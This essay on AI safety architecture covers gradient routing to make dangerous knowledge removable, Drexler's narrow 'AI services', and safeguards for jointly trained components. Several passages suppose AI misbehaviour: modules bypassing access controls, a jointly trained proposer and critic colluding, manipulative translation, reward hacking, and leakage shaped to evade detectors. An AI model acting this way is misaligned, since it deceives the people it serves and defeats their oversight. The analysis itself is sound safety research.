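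Filtering has the same problem, because a larger model can infer more about virology from general biology. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. It has not used GRAM in a production model and says it isn't sure it ever will. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to users who supply the missing information in the prompt. All the GRAM evaluations measure how well a model predicts text rather than whether it can complete a dangerous task.

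### What later joint training might do

Like ordinary joint training, GRAM runs the general weights and the modules together and trains them with a single loss, but the data determine which weights may change. This kind of boundary exists only while the masks are in use, and developers normally train a language model further after pretraining so that it follows instructions and answers helpfully. Roland and colleagues have not instruction-tuned a GRAM model, and they don't know whether doing so would strengthen or erode the separation.

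The two-block example suggests that later training could undo the separation. Routed training leaves G at 2 and B at 4, but G at 4 and B at 2 would give the same output and the same loss. Without a mask, every biology sentence the model predicts badly will change both blocks. If every module is on throughout the later training, the general weights could also come to depend on the modules, as they did when a module was on for all the general text.

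Some of the existing experiments bear on this indirectly. Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights learned from the special topics in the story model:

| General weights learn from special topics | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after attempted relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

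Removing the freeze made the model better at everything, including the topics it was supposed to lose. After attempted relearning, it was almost indistinguishable from an ordinary model. A developer who tunes only for performance would therefore tend to choose the setting with the weakest boundary.

Shilov and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when they removed all the masks from their finished English and Spanish model and measured the gradients from new text, which approximates the first step of later joint training. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights, and English text mainly in the general ones. However, the general weights received gradients of nearly the same size from both languages. The team also acknowledges that the size of a gradient doesn't show what the weights would learn from it.

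The test with half the labels also suggests that a boundary can withstand a lot of unmasked training. But masked batches continued throughout that test and could keep renewing the separation, whereas ordinary instruction tuning would come afterwards and use no masks. Earlier experiments that ended with a joint training stage had mixed results. The logic expert that AlKhamissi and colleagues trained kept its role, but the code expert in Branch-Train-MiX could fall out of use.

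A developer could keep applying GRAM's rules during the later training. That would require labels for the instruction data, including conversations that mix an ordinary request with a little virology. Freezing the general weights for the whole stage would probably not work, since Ai2 found that reinforcement learning made no progress while the shared layers were frozen. GRAM would need to freeze them only when training on restricted subjects, which might avoid that problem.

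The effect would be fairly easy to measure. A team could instruction-tune two copies of a GRAM model, one with the routing rules and one without, then delete the virology module from both. If the copy tuned without the rules had a much higher compute ratio on virology, joint training would have moved virology knowledge into the general weights. The team would also have to test general text with the module deleted, because a model that had come to depend on the module would get worse at everything, and its poor results on virology could be mistaken for successful removal.

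## Proposals to build AI from narrow components

GRAM starts from a single general model and makes parts of it removable. Another proposal is to assemble a capable system from parts that never had the dangerous ability, so that there is nothing to remove. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Each component lacks a particular dangerous capability or aim.
2. The system consists only of these components, connected in known ways.
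3. The system is therefore easier to bound than a single model with the same range of abilities.

A system built from narrow components can be "easier to bound" without being "safe", because components can do things together that none of them can do alone. Suppose one module searches chemistry papers, another plans laboratory procedures and a third orders supplies. Together they might be able to make a poison, even though no single module could. Testing the components one at a time won't reveal this, and testing every group soon becomes impractical, since ten components already form 45 pairs and 120 triples. The builder still gets a record of what each part can contribute, and places to monitor what passes between them.

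The second premise also assumes that the running system contains the same components the builder checked. Joint training after the check makes this false, even though the components keep their names and connections.

### Drexler's AI services

The best-known version of the proposal is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text. Broad ability would come from combining many services, including some that develop new ones. He offers this as an alternative to a single self-improving agent with its own long-term goals.

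Drexler assumes that nobody will understand the inner workings of most components, and looks for ways to control them at their boundaries instead. Information that is absent from everything a component receives, in training and in use, will also be absent from what it produces, however it encodes its messages. A component can infer some things it wasn't given, but nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language.

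Information theory has a precise form of this argument. Let S be the secret, X everything the component receives, and Y its output. If S can affect Y only through X, then

I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; X),

where I is mutual information. If X contains no information about S, neither does Y.

But under joint training, X has to include the gradients. The first of the two multipliers never received the target of 6 as an input, but it ended at 2.77 because of that target. With a target of 12 and the same starting weights, it would have ended at about 3.69. Anyone who knew the starting weights could calculate the target from the multiplier's final weight a, as a√(a² − 3). A builder who checked only the dataset that went into each component would miss the information that reached it through the gradients.

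Drexler also argues from competition for resources that a component that has to be small and fast has no capacity to spare for abilities irrelevant to its task. He adds that a component trained with access to an efficient tool won't learn to do the tool's job itself. This resembles absorption, but the networks that learned two identical adders suggest that the tool has to be easy to access as well as good at its job.

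A component trained on its own task wastes capacity if it learns another module's job. When the components are trained jointly on the final loss, taking over part of that job may be the most efficient way to improve the result. Joint training can therefore make a component broader through the same pressure for efficiency that kept it narrow when it was trained alone.

He also suggests monitoring which services a system calls. A system that organizes food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins should trigger a warning. This monitoring works only if services do what their names indicate. In Branch-Train-MiX, the combined model could still write programs after its router had stopped using the code expert, so a log of calls to that expert would have missed the programming.

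Drexler partly answers the problem of later changes by separating development from use. Developers can collect experience from many running copies, such as a fleet of self-driving cars, train an update centrally, and test it before release. Joint training is compatible with this as long as it happens before the tests, but the tests then have to cover what each component can do as well as how well the system performs.

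He is also less committed to strict boundaries than the phrase "narrow components" suggests. He says that dividing tasks among components with restricted abilities could help with safety. But for a translation system with modules for chemistry, history and mathematics, he expects the best divisions to be soft and to serve efficiency, "not to restrict the capabilities of any part". He cites an early mixture-of-experts translator as evidence that systems divide labour naturally, since its experts specialized without instructions. Later studies found that many experts in language models each handle unrelated subjects, so a division that arises this way can't replace one that somebody has checked.

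### Four kinds of narrowness

A superb translator would need to know about law, chemistry and history, although its only task is to turn one text into another. It would be narrow in one sense and very broad in another. A component can be narrow in its training data, its capabilities, its objective or its interface, and a shared final loss threatens each of these differently:

| What is narrow | Example | What a shared final loss can do |
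| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A module trained only on chemistry texts | Bring in information from other data through gradients |
| Capability | A module that cannot write malware | Teach the missing skill if it improves the result |
| Objective | A translator judged only on accuracy | Replace accuracy with the goal of the whole system |
| Interface | A module that outputs one of ten labels | Encode extra information in the choice of label |

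A component trained on narrow data can learn broader abilities even before joint training. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda from members of the team that developed gradient routing, gives the example of a small network trained to compress and reconstruct images of the digits 0 to 4. The compressed code it learns can also be used to reconstruct the digits 5 to 9. The agenda calls this entanglement, which means that learning one ability inevitably brings another with it.

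Developers often start from a general model when they build a component, so many components have been trained on broad data. Fine-tuning such a model on one job makes it better at that job but doesn't reliably remove its other abilities.

For safety, the most important kind of narrowness is a limit on what a module is able to do. It is also the hardest kind to establish, because a module that fails a test for an ability may still have it. Training on a shared loss can produce a dangerous skill even if the loss doesn't target it. For example, a coding module trained on whether the whole system finishes its tasks could learn to bypass access controls because doing so makes some tasks quicker.

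A component's narrow objective is the easiest kind of narrowness to lose. Suppose a company uses the translator in sales negotiations and trains the assembled system on whether a sale closes. The gradient then favours translations that make the offer sound better than it is. Drexler similarly argues that optimizing AI advisers for results favours manipulating the client's decisions.

Joint training can also weaken one of Drexler's main safeguards, which is to have some systems propose plans and different ones criticize them, so that no single system can mislead people unchallenged. He lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion between such systems more likely. A proposer and a critic trained together on whether the user accepts the plan share both a history and an objective, and the critic can lower the loss by objecting less often.

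Interfaces between modules can leak information, and a small vocabulary only partly limits this. A choice among ten labels can carry up to 3.32 bits, so a hundred such choices can carry up to 332 bits, enough for about 40 ordinary characters of text.

### Would end-to-end training win anyway?

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts much of this view. He thinks a superintelligent system made of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single agent with unlimited goals. He also expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a unified superhuman AI. His main doubt is whether assemblies of services can stay competitive, since more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

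He thinks many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments, for example, he needed an overall impression of the proposal, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the comments.

Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others, though he doesn't object to modules themselves. He expects this approach to be "very uncompetitive" with letting these details emerge through training, because people don't know how the best cognitive structures work. Without the requirement, the term "service" would mean almost nothing, since each lobe of a human brain would count as one. He adds that if many services need the same faculties, merging them into one system would probably be more efficient.

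The experiments show smaller penalties than Ngo's wording suggests. The vocabulary interface in LegoNN and Ai2's separately trained experts each worsened results by less than two points, and blocking the label loss worsened the bird classifier's results by about four. In robot controllers, the direction of the effect varies. But researchers chose tasks for which they could name sensible parts. Essay writing may not be such a task, so these results are weak evidence about the cases that worry Ngo most.

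The claim that end-to-end training works better is easier to defend if it is limited to cases where data and computing power are plentiful. When they are scarce, dividing the system into modules by hand supplies knowledge that a network would otherwise have to learn. With enough of both, a large network could in principle learn the same division or a better one, so it should do at least as well on the kind of data it trained on, though it might still do worse on unfamiliar data. If this is right, systems built from separate components will tend to handle the most difficult tasks at any given time, and end-to-end systems will gradually replace them on the rest.

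Even this version doesn't always hold. Mittal and colleagues trained modular networks on unlimited data, and the networks still usually failed to find the correct division.

Drexler replies that general ability isn't a single task that can be trained end to end. He asks what inputs, outputs and objective would suit a system that has to hold conversations, drive cars and do AI research. He also argues that components learned in depth are more robust. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would benefit from a separate model of how people behave.

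Large language models have weakened the first half of this reply, since they learned conversation, translation and programming together by training on a single loss, next-token prediction. The playground argument has held up better, but it supports broad training data as much as separate components, because a single network could also learn from playgrounds.

Many arrangements fall between a strict assembly and a single network. Suppose a spam filter, a spelling corrector and a translator all use the same language module, and each sends gradients back to it. The shared module may improve for all three. But the spam filter's data then helps shape the representations the translator receives, so we can no longer tell from the translator's own training data what information it lacks. Drexler allows for components that are distinct yet "deeply integrated", and lists end-to-end learning within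 structured systems as a topic for further study. His argument from absent information applies less as builders add more of these links to improve performance.

### The component that coordinates the others

An assembly also needs something to decide which component does what. Ngo thinks that combining modules to perform new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. An overseer trained to do this for arbitrary tasks would have to plan over long periods and would have access to every other module's abilities. If it also pursued its own goals, it could use those modules to achieve them, even if each module was harmless by itself.

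According to Drexler, coordination needs less knowledge than this. For example, the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant overlaps only partly with the organic chemistry and mechanical engineering involved in running it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of how well such a system could compete.

Whatever form the overseer takes, a builder can train it while keeping the other components frozen. This makes training easier because those components can't drift as the first multiplier did, and inspections of them stay valid. However, all the new learning then happens in the overseer, the least narrow part of the system, which can learn sequences of calls that nobody tested.

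Developers may remove a boundary that exists to make training easier once it stops being useful. For example, a developer with specialist models for mathematics, law and programming can have each one produce worked examples, then train a single general model to imitate them all, which is a form of distillation. The general model is simpler to run and can handle a request that involves all three subjects, but all its abilities are in one set of weights, so inspecting the specialist models would reveal little about what it can't do.

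The developers in the earlier examples separated components for similar practical reasons. Ai2 wanted to upgrade one skill at a time, and Physical Intelligence wanted its robots to keep following instructions. Neither purpose requires a component to lack an ability, so a developer with the same purpose would have little reason to keep the boundary if a better method became available.

### Generalists with chosen incapacities

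*Selective modularity* avoids part of the dispute about competitiveness because one network would learn from nearly all the available data, and developers would control only where it stores a few safety-relevant things. One goal is a physics research assistant that knows nothing about human society, cybersecurity or its own implementation. The developer would train it on broad data such as the whole internet, use gradient routing to concentrate certain central concepts in removable weights, then delete those weights.

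Filtering would be a poor way to produce this assistant, because almost everything people write contains traces of human society, and removing them all would leave too little to train on. The agenda's hypothesis is that absorption would draw the scattered, unlabelled information toward the concepts the developer had routed. GRAM has since removed virology and three other subjects, but these are far narrower than human society.

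Routing might also be used to isolate a model's aims. A developer could deliberately teach a model to reward hack (earn its reward without doing the intended task) while confining that learning to one region. Deleting the region might then remove the tendency in other situations too. The agenda presents this as a project to try and states that it has no settled way to distinguish a capability from a disposition.

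The same approach could supply the components for a system in which several AI agents work together, each with different abilities disabled. *Selective modularity* calls this subagent access control. For example, the agent that reads messages from strangers might have no knowledge of programming, while the one that writes code might know little about people. Each agent would otherwise remain a capable generalist, which would ease the problem of combining weak services. It is an open question whether this can work without an unacceptable loss of performance.

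According to the agenda, a very capable model might work out the missing knowledge during a task, but having to do so would make it less effective at causing harm and easier to monitor. This argument is reasonable for a single task but weaker for agents with a shared memory, since one agent could derive the knowledge once and save it for the others.

*Selective modularity* gives three reasons the programme could fail. Controlling a network's internals is cruder than training its behaviour, the useful kinds of structure may reduce performance too much, and the achievable kinds may not help with safety.

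### What each safeguard costs

A builder who wants to train an assembly without losing track of its components has four main options:

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it leaves unguarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the checked components | They can't adapt to the task | New components, and new uses of the old ones |
| Restrict the gradients | Needs labels or separate losses | Information in forward signals and in each component's own data |
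| Supervise each component's output | Somebody has to know what a good output is | Hidden abilities, and information that the graders overlook |
| Recheck after joint training | Repeated after every update | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Freezing is by far the easiest to verify, because an inspector can compare the stored weights before and after training. But sometimes it doesn't work at all, as with the shirt-folding robot and Ai2's reinforcement learning.

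Restricting gradients lets components continue to learn. This is harder in a finished model, where much of the internal structure is already fixed. *Selective modularity* suggests confining new learning to an added module, which would leave less to inspect. Another suggestion is to find, for example, the region that handles reasoning about people and protect it while the model trains on mathematics. But protecting the region wouldn't stop other weights from learning the same thing.

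Supervising modules' outputs is often called process supervision when it covers the steps of a task. It works best where people can judge a step without knowing the final result. Suppose one module summarizes a patient's records and another suggests a diagnosis. If the only loss is on the diagnosis, the summarizer may learn to include hints about the answer. Doctors can prevent some of this by grading the summary against the records, but grading takes expert time, and a summary can pass with hints still in its wording.

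Training on every available check can also make the checks useless. *Selective modularity* compares this to a teacher who can detect only some cheating. If the teacher acts on every case they detect during the midterms, students have a reason to cheat in ways that are harder to detect on the final exam. Adding a leakage detector's score to the loss similarly favours leakage that the detector can't find. A builder should therefore keep at least one test out of training, even though training on it might reduce leakage in the short term.

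Rechecking can include trying to restore the forbidden ability with a little fine-tuning. Testers can try only some inputs, and an untested one might produce a harmful output. The test relies on the conjecture that if such an input exists, some small change to the component's weights would produce a harmful output on an input that testers can try. If the conjecture is true and no such change exists, the untested inputs are safe too.

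*Selective modularity* treats the conjecture as an open question and notes that counterexamples are possible. Even if the conjecture is true, a search could miss a change that exists. The test can also give false positives, because fine-tuning may teach the component a skill it didn't have. Comparing the result with a model that never learned the subject, as Roland and colleagues did, helps distinguish relearning a skill from learning it for the first time.

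Freezing components that have passed inspection is the best default when performance permits. Otherwise, the builder has to recheck even if other safeguards are in place, because only a recheck examines the weights that will actually run. The recheck has to cover the individual components, the overseer and the assembled system, and come after the last change to the weights. If customers can fine-tune the system, that last change happens after release.
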